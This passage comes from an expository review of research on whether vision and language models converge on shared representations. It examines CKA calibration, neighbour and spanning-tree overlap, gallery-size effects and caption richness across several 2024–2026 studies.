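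The same pattern appeared when networks trained on video were compared with the three families of language models on 1,024 captioned clips. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with capability. Neighbour overlap rose with the quality of the language model, but only for the two larger video networks.

The hypothesis says that models agree on who is near whom but not on how near. The first half has good support. The second half, as far as it concerns nearby items, depends on a version of CKA that replaces inner products with

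$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. At $\sigma=0.1$, only very close items count, and the calibrated score fell to about zero for most pairs of models. Gröger and colleagues concluded that the models don't share exact local distances.

But this bandwidth may be too small to test anything. Two vectors of length 1 whose cosine is 0.9 are close by most standards, but their similarity under this kernel is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. Nearly all the entries outside the table's diagonal are then close to zero, which would explain why the raw scores were close to 1 and shuffling made no difference. At $\sigma=0.5$ the same two vectors have a similarity of 0.67, and the models agreed more than expected by chance. The calibrated score first rose with model size and then levelled off, so the models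 seem to agree partly on distances.

### A global measure that ignores distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If only one keeps its trend after the correction, either difference could be the reason. Junwon You, Mihyun Jang and colleagues raised this objection in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* and built measures that separate scale from content.

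| | Which items are related | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Neighbour overlap | Neighbour overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |

A minimum spanning tree connects all $n$ items with $n-1$ links of the smallest possible total length. One way to build it is to go through the pairs from closest to most distant, linking any two items that are not already connected, directly or through other items. Spanning-tree overlap is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

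In the five-word example from the first section, model A orders the words dog, wolf, cat, octopus, jellyfish, and its tree links each word to the next. Model B's order is cat, dog, wolf, jellyfish, octopus. The trees share the links between dog and wolf and between octopus and jellyfish, so the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The overlap expected by chance is $2/n$ for $n$ items, which is 0.4 for five words but only 0.002 for 1,024 items.

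On the same 204 pairs of models, and with the same calibration, spanning-tree overlap was significantly above chance for every pair and generally rose with model size. It also tracked neighbour overlap closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods if it is measured by which items are related rather than by how far apart they are.

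To test distances, they kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared one a weight:

$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X(i,j)-\log \tilde D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tilde D$ is a distance divided by the model's 90th-percentile distance, and $\tau$ is a tolerance (unrelated to the threshold above). If one model places two items 10% farther apart than the other does, the link between them has a weight of 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.00007 at $\tau=0.01$.

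Average alignment fell at nearly the same rate for both scales as the tolerance became stricter. Neighbour overlap kept 86% of its unweighted value at $\tau=1$, 39% at 0.1 and 6% at 0.01, while spanning-tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 5.5%. Some fall is inevitable because a stricter tolerance can only lower the weights. It is more informative that the rise in alignment with model size also flattened, for both vision and language models. The two scales diverged only at extreme settings. At $\tau=0.0001$, 90% of model pairs were still significantly aligned on neighbours, compared with 40% on the spanning tree.

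The flattening supports the view that models converge on relations more than on distances. But the strictest settings are too strict to be informative. At $\tau=0.01$, a mismatch of 1% reduces a link's weight to 0.37, and nobody would expect a vision model and a language model to agree that precisely. At the lenient end, keeping 86% of the score corresponds to a typical mismatch of roughly 17%. Unrelated models might match almost as closely, because distances between long vectors often fall within a narrow range.

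### Nearest neighbours inside the spanning tree

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, questioned how global the spanning tree is, pointing out that it always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. If a tree lacked such a link, adding it would create a loop. Removing the item's other link in that loop, which is longer, would then leave a shorter tree, so the original tree was not minimal.

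These nearest-neighbour links must make up at least half of any spanning tree. They made up about 85% in the language models that Shi and colleagues examined. The remaining links, called bridges, join separate clusters of nearest neighbours. In model A of the five-word example, the only bridge runs from cat to octopus.

They then compared 136 pairs of vision and language models on 2,047 images and captions. About 88% of the links that two trees shared were nearest-neighbour links. This figure means little by itself, because a random selection of links from the tree would contain about 85%. But it helps explain the rank correlation of 0.968, because spanning-tree overlap can hardly vary independently of neighbour overlap if most of every tree consists of nearest-neighbour links.

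Bridges test global agreement better than nearest-neighbour links do. When Shi and colleagues compared middle layers, two trees typically shared 1.6% of their bridges. The figure for last layers was 3.5%, and chance would give about 0.1%. Nearest-neighbour links were only 1.25 to 1.4 times as likely as bridges to be shared. So the models agree on some structure beyond nearest neighbours, and spanning-tree overlap measures more than neighbour overlap does.

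It is unclear whether this agreement grows with model size. Among five sizes of the language model BLOOMZ, the average rank correlation between size and bridge overlap was −0.16 for middle layers and 0.57 for last layers, and the latter was not significant after correction for multiple tests ($p=0.23$). An average pair of models shared only 5 to 11 bridges, so a trend would be hard to detect. The case that You and colleagues make for global convergence requires bridge overlap to grow with model size, which has not been shown so far.

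### From weak to strong agreement

Shi and colleagues argue that much of the dispute arises because the studies ask for different degrees of agreement. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of models that meets the first also meets the second. For exact agreement, the main criteria form a sequence from weak to strong:

| Two models agree exactly on | Measure that depends on this |
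|---|---|
| Each item's $k$ nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap |
| Each item's ranking of all the others | |
| The order of all pairwise distances | RSA with rank correlation |
| All distances, up to a common factor and offset | RSA with ordinary correlation |
| All distances, up to a common factor | Linear CKA |
| All distances | |

The order of all distances determines the spanning tree, but the neighbour lists do not, because building the tree requires comparing pairs that have no item in common, such as dog–wolf and octopus–jellyfish. The tree does not determine the neighbour lists either, so two models can agree on one and disagree on the other. The full set of criteria, including combinations of these, forms what mathematicians call a lattice.

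In their formal model, Huh and colleagues propose that models end up meeting the strongest criterion, in the last row of the table, but their evidence comes from neighbour overlap, which depends only on the weakest, in the first row. Even a perfect overlap of 1 wouldn't show that models meet any of the stronger criteria. This ordering is useful for organising the dispute, but it is guaranteed only for exact agreement, which real models never reach. When agreement is partial, a high score on a strong criterion doesn't guarantee a high score on a weak one. For example, two unrelated models with very long vectors can have a CKA near 1 while their neighbour overlap stays at chance.

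The size of the gallery also matters because in a larger gallery each item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so comparing them tests finer distinctions. The paper also contains theorems on how training affects which criteria are met by separate runs.

One possible explanation of the Aristotelian result is that vision and language models rank distances in the same order, but one stretches large distances more than the other. Neighbour overlap would then be perfect, while CKA could be low. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting one model's squared distances to the other's with increasingly flexible curves. At middle layers, rescaling by a common factor accounted for 68% of the discrepancy, and adding an offset accounted for another 19%. Allowing any curve that preserves the order added only 0.04%, so uneven stretching explains almost none of the discrepancy. Most of what remained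 was scatter, meaning that the two models rank some pairs' distances differently.

### When calibration removes the CKA trend

The other part of their critique concerns the correction itself. If one shuffles the captions, the average CKA between two layers is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1}$$

The participation ratio, $\mathrm{PR}$, measures how many directions a layer effectively uses. It equals $r$ if the variation is spread evenly over $r$ directions and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. The chance level depends on the number of directions in use, not on the number of entries in the vector. If both layers use 150 directions, the chance level with 1,024 items is 150/1023, or about 0.15.

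This number differs between layers, which causes a problem when one takes the maximum over layer pairs before calibrating. The observed maximum comes from the layer pair with the highest similarity, but the threshold comes mostly from the pair with the highest chance level, which may be a different pair.

In BLOOMZ, the observed maximum typically came from layers near the end of the language model, while the highest chance level was mostly in its first two layers. From the smallest to the largest model, the maximum rose from 0.336 to 0.384 and the threshold rose by about the same amount, from 0.135 to 0.184, so calibration removed the trend. But the layers that produced the maximum had thresholds between 0.107 and 0.121, which grew much less with model size. When Shi and colleagues subtracted those thresholds instead, most of the trend returned.

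They repeated the analysis on three more families. The table shows the average rank correlation between language-model size and CKA, where 1 means that CKA rises with each increase in size.

| Family | Sizes | Maximum over layers, raw | Maximum, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
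| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

When the score was the maximum over layers, calibration erased or reversed the rise of CKA with model size in LLaMA-1 and weakened it sharply in OpenLLaMA. When the layers were fixed in advance, calibrated CKA rose with size in all four families. Calibration changed the trend for neighbour overlap by no more than 0.06 in any family, as expected for a measure with the same chance level everywhere.

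The reversal in LLaMA-1 is the most striking result, and Shi and colleagues had predicted a drop there from the participation ratios before computing any similarity scores for the two larger models. The mismatch between layers does not explain the reversal, because the highest similarity and the highest chance level both occur in late layers. Subtracting the threshold of the layers that produced the maximum still gave −0.91, and calibrating every layer pair before taking the maximum gave −0.88. The chance level in those layers grew faster than the score, so the calibration worked as intended. However, with only three model sizes, the lowest possible $p$-value is 1/6.

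The procedure probably hid a real trend in BLOOMZ, and the answer for LLaMA-1 depends on which layers one compares. Neither case proves that global geometry converges, but together they undermine the conclusion that it does not.

The rerun's main contrast, between CKA and neighbour overlap, was also much smaller on Shi and colleagues' models. Across 187 pairs, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and language-model rank from 0.50 to 0.40, whereas Gröger and colleagues had reported a fall from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at 0.51. The disagreement over unbiased CKA is harder to dismiss, because this version already has a chance level of zero and calibration should barely affect it. Its correlation moved only from 0.37 to 0.36 on these models, but Gröger and colleagues had found a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. Shi and colleagues could not identify the reason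 for this difference. Their set lacked the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion parameters.

They also found that the number of layers added almost nothing to the chance level. Taking the maximum score over all layer pairs in each shuffle, then averaging over shuffles, gave a value only about 0.00006 above the highest average for any single pair. The depth problem occurs in simulations with independent layers, but in these networks nearly all of the correction for CKA comes from the number of directions the layers use.

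The trend in neighbour overlap has therefore held up better than any other part of the 2024 evidence. Calibration leaves it almost unchanged in all three papers, and neither long vectors nor a search over layers can explain it. The Aristotelian hypothesis's claim that models do not converge globally is much less secure, because the evidence for it changes with the measure and the choice of layers.

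Even the neighbour trend depends on whether extreme values are capped before vectors are compared, a choice separate from the correction for chance. Huh and colleagues capped them, and the later papers did the same. With capping, neighbour overlap at the middle layers of BLOOMZ rose with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.84. When Shi and colleagues skipped the capping and only scaled each vector to length 1, that correlation became −0.92, and the one for CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00. This result covers one model family at one depth, and there are good reasons for capping, but it means that a few extreme values can determine whether larger models appear to converge or diverge.

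## Repeating the test with millions of items and newer language models

The 2024 comparison of vision and language models used 1,024 image-caption pairs, and most later reanalyses kept those pairs. In April 2026, Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours to as many as 15 million items, and the neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model fell almost to zero. They also found that newer language models do not continue the 2024 trend on most benchmarks. Alexei Efros, a member of the team, had already criticised the 2024 test.

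### Why a small gallery favours agreement

Koepke and colleagues use a photograph of a car to illustrate the problem. If a small gallery contains only one other car, that car's image is the nearest neighbour in the vision model, and its caption is the nearest neighbour in the language model. The models agree, but only because the gallery has no better candidate. If we add many more cars, the nearest image may show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption may describe a car of the same make, whatever its pose. Both neighbours are sensible, but they come from different image-caption pairs, so the overlap is zero.

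Agreement in the small gallery shows that both models separate cars from other things, but it is weak evidence that they arrange the cars in the same way.

The neighbours in the 2024 test were fairly distant. In OpenLLaMA, the average cosine similarity between a caption and its nearest neighbour was 0.50 among 1,024 captions and 0.76 among a million. For images in DINOv2, it rose from 0.80 to 0.91.

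### From a thousand items to 15 million

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and looked for their neighbours in two larger galleries, one with a million pairs from Wikipedia and the other with 15 million from LAION, a collection of images and accompanying text from the web. They first removed near-identical images and repeated captions, because copies would be neighbours in any model and would inflate the overlap. The caption "coat of arms" alone appeared 2,716 times in the Wikipedia data.

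The table shows the overlap between DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA. The multiples of chance use the chance level $k/(n-1)$.

| Gallery | Overlap, $k=10$ | Multiple of chance | Overlap, $k=1$ | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 14 | 0.058 | 59 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 12,000 | 0.001 | 15,000 |

An overlap of 0.008 means one shared neighbour for about every 12 queries. At $k=1$, the models agreed on roughly one query out of 1,024. Many of the remaining matches in the large galleries were near-duplicates the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

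As the gallery grows, the overlap falls, but chance falls faster, so the overlap becomes a much larger multiple of chance. Koepke and colleagues put the multiple at about 800 for 15 million items, but that figure fits the chance level for one million. Using the chance level for 15 million gives a larger multiple. This doesn't weaken their argument, because two identical representations would share all their neighbours in a gallery of any size, and these two share less than 1%.

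Neighbour overlap can persist in a large gallery when both models take the same kind of input. Koepke and colleagues also compared such pairs, using Wikipedia galleries of up to a million items. At $k=1$, the overlap between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and the overlap between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. High overlap is easier to achieve in these pairs because the two models share a training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, which have different training recipes, had a lower overlap. Still, no same-modality pair lost more than about half of its overlap as the gallery grew, while the vision-language pair lost about 98%.

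The fall in overlap doesn't depend on the particular models either. It also occurred when Koepke and colleagues used larger versions of both models, replaced DINOv2 with CLIP, or replaced OpenLLaMA with Gemma or Mistral. The overlap still fell when they chose the best pair of layers separately for each gallery size. New captions of about 500 words raised the overlap, but it still fell as the gallery grew.

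### The nearest one per cent

The overlap stayed stable when the number of nearest neighbours compared, $k$, grew with the gallery size, at $k=n/100$. With 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours per query. The 2024 test used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the 2024 test measured agreement on broad categories.

They make the same objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis, which is that models share local neighbourhoods but not global geometry. Gröger and colleagues had tested it on about a thousand items. In a set that small, even the ten nearest neighbours can be quite different from the query, so on this view the "local" agreement that survived their correction was also coarse.

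However, the models may share somewhat more than broad categories. If they agreed on which 1% of the gallery's 15 million items are nearest to a query but ordered the items within that 1% independently, the expected overlap at $k=10$ would be 10/150,000, or about 0.00007. The measured overlap of 0.008 is more than a hundred times higher. This is only weak evidence of finer agreement, because missed duplicates could account for much of the difference.

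The capability trend matters more for the hypothesis than the level of agreement. With a million items and $k$ still at 10, the differences between language models shrank and the 2024 trend disappeared, but it returned at $k=n/100$. Better language models agree more with vision models about the nearest 1% of items. There is no sign that they agree more about the ten nearest neighbours, though a rise would be harder to see there because the scores are so low.

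Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern for video and audio, using 100,000 captioned clips of each and the language model Gemma 2. The overlap fell as the gallery grew at fixed $k$ but stayed stable at $k=n/100$. Even with only a thousand clips, alignment rose only slightly with language-model quality for video and not at all for audio, perhaps because the audio captions are very short. These tests covered fewer models and smaller galleries, so they are weaker evidence than the image results.

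### Fifty-five language models

Koepke and colleagues then returned to the 1,024 items and $k=10$ to test the 2024 trend as a prediction. For each benchmark, they took the straight line that predicts the 19 older models' alignment with DINOv2 from their scores, applied it to 36 newer models, including Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and measured how well it did:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{new}}=1-\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

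Here $a_i$ is a newer model's alignment, $\hat a_i$ is the line's prediction, and $\bar a$ is the average alignment of the newer models. A value of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than using the average for every model, and a negative value means they are worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | $R^2$, 19 older models | $R^2$, 36 newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
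| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The −1.75 for GSM8K means that the line's squared errors were 2.75 times as large as those from guessing the average. A negative value alone does not show that alignment has stopped rising, because a slower rise could also produce one. The plots are more direct evidence, because they show that newer models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model of the 2024 set, did not have higher alignment with DINOv2.

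Some benchmarks are more informative than others. The line already fitted the older models poorly on GSM8K, MMLU and LogiQA2, so its failure on newer ones is unsurprising. ARC is a better test because the line fitted the older models well there but still failed on the newer ones. Wikitext is closest to the measure of text prediction in the main 2024 experiment, and the trend partly continued there. However, Koepke and colleagues give HellaSwag and Wikitext less weight because recent models have little room left to improve on them.

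One possible explanation is that developers now give models extra training after the text-prediction stage, which could raise reasoning scores without bringing the models closer to vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this by separating 25 recent models without such training from 20 with it. The line failed for both groups on all six benchmarks, including HellaSwag (−0.23 for models without extra training) and Wikitext (−0.27), so extra training cannot be the whole explanation. The partial success on these two benchmarks also depends on which models are pooled. Part of the drop may be due to the formula, which compares the line with each group's own average, because that average is harder to beat if the models in a group have similar alignment.

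The line also failed on all six benchmarks when neighbour overlap was replaced with RSA or CKA, both corrected for chance. The failure matters more for RSA because it had shown a clear trend among the older models.

The main limitation is that only the language models changed. Koepke and colleagues found that alignment levelled off against all four sizes of DINOv2 they used, but any fixed vision model may limit how much a language model can share with it. Huh and colleagues expect convergence when both vision and language models improve, and Koepke and colleagues leave that test to future work. Herbst and colleagues' results offer a small clue, since two newer models, DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B, scored no higher than the best pair of 2024. But this is a single pair, and the newest models in either study date from 2025.

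### The crossing law

Shi and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the collapse in large galleries is at least partly a change of scale, because with $k$ fixed at 10, the test compares the models over shorter distances as the gallery grows. Similarly, two maps that misplace every building by 100 metres will agree on which towns are nearest but not on which houses are, even though the maps' errors haven't changed.

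Their crossing law relates the overlap to the number of items that cross a boundary. Take a query and its $k$ nearest neighbours in model A. Now draw a boundary around the same query in model B. Some of A's neighbours will fall outside it, and some items that were not A's neighbours will fall inside. Choose the boundary so that the expected numbers of both are equal, and call this number $\kappa$. If the gallery items are independent random draws and the distances vary continuously, the expected number of A's neighbours missing from B's list is close to $\kappa$:

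$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{missing neighbours}]-\kappa\,\big|\le\sqrt{\kappa/2}$$

For example, if $k=10$ and $\kappa=8$, the average number of missing neighbours is between 6 and 10, so the expected overlap is between 0 and 0.4. The law gives a narrower range for longer lists, such as about 0.14 to 0.26 when $k=100$ and $\kappa=80$.

As the gallery grows, the boundary moves inwards, so a disagreement between the models that was once too small to move an item across it can now move many. As a result, $\kappa$ rises and the overlap falls, even though neither model has changed.

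How far the overlap falls depends on how the models differ at short distances. Shi and colleagues conjecture that there are three possible outcomes as the gallery grows without limit:

- The overlap approaches 1 if the models' distances around each item differ only by a common factor.
- It approaches a value between 0 and 1 if both models vary smoothly but stretch the surroundings of an item differently in different directions.
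- It approaches 0 if one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together.

Vision and language models seem to fit the third case. Hundreds of different coats of arms can have nearly the same caption, so a language model places them together while a vision model keeps them apart. Shi and colleagues have not proved the conjecture.

They also ran their own experiment on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, increasing the gallery from 256 to 16,384 images. The median overlap between vision and language models at $k=10$ fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The slope in the table is the change in log overlap per unit change in log gallery size, and the last column gives the share of the overlap that would remain at that slope after this 64-fold increase.

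| Models compared | Median slope | Overlap left |
|---|---|---|
| Language models differing only in random seed | −0.01 | 96% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | 42% |
| Vision and language models | −0.57 | 9% |
| Chance | −1.00 | 1.6% |

The change of scale was the same for every pair, so it can't explain why scores fell so much more for vision-language pairs than for the others. Those pairs must disagree more at short distances, which is essentially what Koepke and colleagues concluded. The reply works better against the idea that the original agreement existed only because the gallery was small. If $k$ grows in proportion to the gallery, the test keeps its original scale and the agreement remains. In the COCO experiment, scores for $k=10$ and $k=100$ differed by at most 4% when $k/n$ was the same.

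The crossing law is a theorem, but it doesn't yet show how much of the collapse comes from the change of scale. Shi and colleagues planned to use it to predict overlaps on new data, but they abandoned the test because none of their methods for estimating the necessary quantities passed a preliminary check.

In an earlier abstract, Koepke and colleagues called the evidence for the hypothesis "fragile". In the revised abstract, they call it weaker than later work suggests and say that the 2024 measure captures only coarse structure. The revised wording fits the results better, since the coarse agreement is stable.

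### Should convergence include fine detail?

Koepke and colleagues argue that full convergence would require fine-grained agreement, because identical representations agree at every scale. This is a fair reading of the endpoint proposed by Huh and colleagues, who derive it for one-to-one observations. Such observations lose no information about the world, but captions do. If a caption doesn't mention a car's pose, a language model can't use it to arrange cars by pose, so some of the disagreement must come from the data.

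Comparisons within one modality show that at least some of the fine ordering among similar items is systematic. The nearest caption out of a million is the same in two sizes of OpenLLaMA about 60% of the time. This counts against the objection that fine distinctions are arbitrary and that it hardly matters which of a thousand similar cars comes first.

The 2024 trend is evidence of convergence if "converging" means becoming more alike, since coarse agreement is enough for that. Approaching one shared representation would also require the fine detail to converge, and there is no evidence so far that it does. The missing trend at fine scales is a more serious problem for the hypothesis than the low overlap itself.

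Phillip Isola, the senior author of the 2024 paper, has discussed these disagreements with Koepke and colleagues, who thank him in their paper. In January 2026, before their results appeared, he told Quanta Magazine that vision and language models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". The closest thing to a published response is *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026), which he co-supervised later that year. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues call the extent of convergence unclear and accept that the geometry shared across modalities is "mainly coarse", but they show that coarse geometry is enough to match images with text without any paired examples.

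Their method groups each model's vectors into 30 clusters and pairs the clusters whose arrangement is most similar, measured by CKA. It repeats this on different samples, combines the results into a first guess at which items correspond, and refines a rotation from one model's space to the other's. Schnaus and colleagues tested it on 21 pairs of vision and language models using COCO. On average, 15% of the candidates were closer to a query than its true match, compared with 50% for random matching and 0.06% for CLIP. When the images and captions came from different datasets, so that no true pairs existed, the figure was 24%.

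Among 1,000 candidates, the true match would therefore rank behind about 150 others. The method usually finds the right kind of scene but not the right caption. Because it uses no correct pairs, this result supports the claim that the coarse agreement is real. It also supports Koepke and colleagues' view of where the agreement ends. Schnaus and colleagues found that coarse clusters matched more consistently than local neighbourhoods, which is hard to reconcile with the Aristotelian hypothesis.

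## What pictures hold that captions do not

Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, which could explain why vision and language models agree on broad categories but not on fine detail. Huh and colleagues raised this objection to their own hypothesis in 2024. They asked whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

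### The information cap

The mathematical argument for convergence covers only one-to-one observations. For other kinds of data, Huh and colleagues proposed a weaker version, in which models converge fully if their inputs carry enough information and the models have enough capacity. Otherwise, the models' capacity and the mutual information between the inputs (how much one input reveals about the other) limit how closely the models can align.

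They offered this as a starting point and gave no formula for converting mutual information into an alignment score, so the cap does not predict how well a given set of captions should do. It is also only an upper limit. Koepke and colleagues point out that a photograph's pixel values could be written out as text without losing any information, but a language model would be unlikely to arrange such strings the way a vision model arranges photographs. Low alignment can therefore mean that captions lack information or that the models organise the same information differently.

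Huh and colleagues wrote that the cap "might or might not be practically important". They doubted its importance because CLIP, which learns only what images and captions have in common, still does well on many pure vision tasks. This is a fair point, but many standard vision tests measure whether a model can identify the kind of object in a picture, which captions tend to mention.

Image-caption datasets contain few sentences about ideas such as free speech, because no photograph matches them. The datasets can therefore test only half of the objection, and the experiments below mostly measure what captions lack rather than what pictures lack.

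### Longer captions

Huh and colleagues ran a preliminary test on Densely Captioned Images, a dataset of photographs with long descriptions. They had Llama 3 summarise each description at several lengths and averaged the alignment over all their vision and language models. Longer summaries gave higher alignment, as expected if the detail missing from captions limits alignment.

Koepke and colleagues extended the test to much longer captions. They used the ImageNet validation set, which contains photographs of 1,000 classes of objects, and asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to describe each photograph at seven lengths, from one sentence of under 15 words to at least 1,000 words. They then compared DINOv2 with 12 language models. Alignment rose with caption length but stopped rising at 100 to 250 words.

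The same thing happened with the 1,024 Wikipedia images from the 2024 test. As Gemini's captions grew longer, RSA between vision and language rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, levelling off at about 250 words. The original Wikipedia captions scored lower than Gemini's captions of any length. Language models also agreed less with each other on the original captions. Two models from different families had an RSA of 0.75 on those, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 between language models on Gemini's. Poor captions therefore lowered the scores in the 2024 paper and in the reanalyses that reused its data.

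#### More text without more information

Long and short captions differ in more than the amount of information they contain. In *Dynamic Reflections*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn each detailed video caption into ten short ones, using only details from the original. One description of a cooking video became "Person making a burger", "Burger assembled on a wooden board" and eight similar phrases. Three of these short captions joined together aligned better with the video models than the full original did.

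The short captions contain nothing new, so an information cap can't explain the gain. They may help because they repeat the main subject, which gives it more weight when the language model's vectors are averaged over the text. Whatever the reason, the form of a caption affects alignment, so when alignment rises with caption length, added information is not the only cause.

#### Several captions for each scene

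Captions by different people add details, but they also average out each writer's quirks. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) separates these quirks from what the captions share. It treats a caption's vector as the sum of a part that depends on the scene and a deviation specific to that caption. If the deviations have nothing to do with the images, linear CKA splits into three factors:

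$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{measured}}=\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{scene}}\times r_{\text{image}}\times r_{\text{text}}$$

The first factor compares the average vectors for each scene. Each reliability $r$ is the size of the scene-related covariance divided by the size of the total covariance, and equals 1 if all captions of a scene get the same vector. If the measured CKA is 0.42, and the images have a reliability of 1 and the captions 0.7, the agreement about scenes is 0.42 / 0.7 = 0.6. Estimating the captions' reliability requires several captions per image. The correction can't recover details that every caption omits, because these never enter the scene average.

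Zhu and colleagues measured the combined effect on 1,024 ten-second videos from the VATEX dataset, each with ten captions by different people. Using all ten captions instead of one raised neighbour overlap by about 60%. Showing the vision model more frames also helped. For the largest DINOv2 model and the language model Gemma 2, the scores closely followed the curve

$$\text{overlap}=0.365-0.046\,n_f^{-1.76}-0.132\,n_c^{-1.40}$$

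where $n_f$ is the number of frames and $n_c$ the number of captions. With one frame and one caption, the formula gives 0.19, close to the 0.16 of the 2024 paper. Ten captions raise this to 0.31, and no amount of further data takes it above 0.365. For VideoMAEv2, a model trained on video without text, the limit is 0.41.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that earlier work reported low scores largely because its test data was meagre. This is a reasonable but partial explanation of the 0.16 score. The score can nearly double without any change to the models, but even at the limit they would still disagree on about six of every ten neighbours. Captions beyond the tenth could add only 0.005 to the score.

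### Comparison with pairs of vision models

Even two vision models don't agree perfectly, so Koepke and colleagues used the agreement between vision models as a ceiling for agreement between vision and language. They applied RSA to all images together, to the images within each class, and to the average vector of each class.

| Measure on ImageNet | What it compares | Vision-language score as a share of the ceiling |
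|---|---|---|
| CKA | Mostly the strongest directions of variation | 83–92% |
| RSA, all images | The order of all distances | 51–58% |
| RSA, within classes | The order of distances inside one class | 77–85% |
| RSA, between classes | The order of distances between class averages | About 84% |

The 51–58% for all images depends on which vision models set the ceiling. Vision models from the same family had an RSA of about 0.95, but DINOv2 and DINOv3 reached only about 0.82. With 500-word captions, DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA scored 0.55, which is 58% of 0.95 and 67% of 0.82. Less closely related vision models might agree even less, which would raise the share further, but the gap would remain large.

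### Missing information or different organisation?

Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how models organise information. They argue that missing descriptions can't be the cause, because richer captions narrow the gap but leave the scores well below the ceiling. Language models also represent fine distinctions within a class consistently, scoring 0.94 to 0.98 when compared with each other. Koepke and colleagues compare the two kinds of model to animals that each live in their own *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular species perceives it.

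Neither argument rules out missing information. Two people who read the same incomplete report will agree about its contents, so high agreement between language models given identical captions doesn't show that the captions are complete. Longer captions may not fill the gaps, since a single model wrote all the captions and several hundred extra words about lighting and texture may still not specify an object's exact shape or pose. Averaging the vectors of hundreds of tokens could also lose details that are in the text.

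A better test would directly measure how much of an image's information its caption keeps. For future work, Koepke and colleagues suggest checking whether the image can be reconstructed from the caption. Another useful control would be to compare two language models, each given a different, independently written caption of the same picture. Omissions would lower their agreement too, so it would be a fairer ceiling than the agreement between two vision models given identical pixels.

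A small experiment on the order of events shows the difference in organisation more clearly. Zhu and colleagues used 180 synthetic clips in which one coloured shape appears before or after another. For the caption "A red circle appears after a blue circle", the nearest neighbour in the language models tended to be "A blue circle appears after a red circle", which has the same words but the opposite meaning. The equivalent caption, "A blue circle appears before a red circle", was farther away. Video models ranked the related clips differently. The caption states the order of events explicitly, so the language models' input contained this information, but their representations depended more on the wording. This may apply only to the fairly early layers that the experiment used.

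#### Which images the models disagree about

Koepke and colleagues also say that vision and language models agree on categories and disagree mainly about the fine structure within them. Their figures fit this claim poorly. Agreement within classes reaches 77–85% of its ceiling, about the same as agreement between class averages, while agreement on the ordering of all images reaches only 51–58%. If the disagreement were mainly within classes, agreement within classes should be the lowest of the three.

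The share for all images is low for a different reason. With 15 images from each of 1,000 classes, only about one pair of images in a thousand comes from the same class. The score therefore depends almost entirely on comparisons between classes, such as whether a photograph of a beagle is closer to one of a teapot or one of a trombone. Many of these distances are nearly equal, so small details of the individual photographs can decide their order. Averaging the images of each class removes most of those details, which would explain why the class averages agree so much better.

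Another experiment by Koepke and colleagues supports this reading. They reduced each representation to its strongest directions of variation. With only three directions, the RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. Restoring the rest lowered it to 0.55. Across the 12 language models, the drop was 0.10 to 0.25 for individual images but only 0.05 to 0.08 for class averages. The weaker directions are not just noise, because restoring them lowered the RSA between two vision models by only 0.02 and between two language models by only 0.003.

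The disagreement therefore comes from details of individual pictures, but these details mostly affect comparisons between unrelated things. If such comparisons matter little, as Huh and colleagues suggested, the 51–58% figure is less damaging than it looks, though it still counts against their proposed endpoint.

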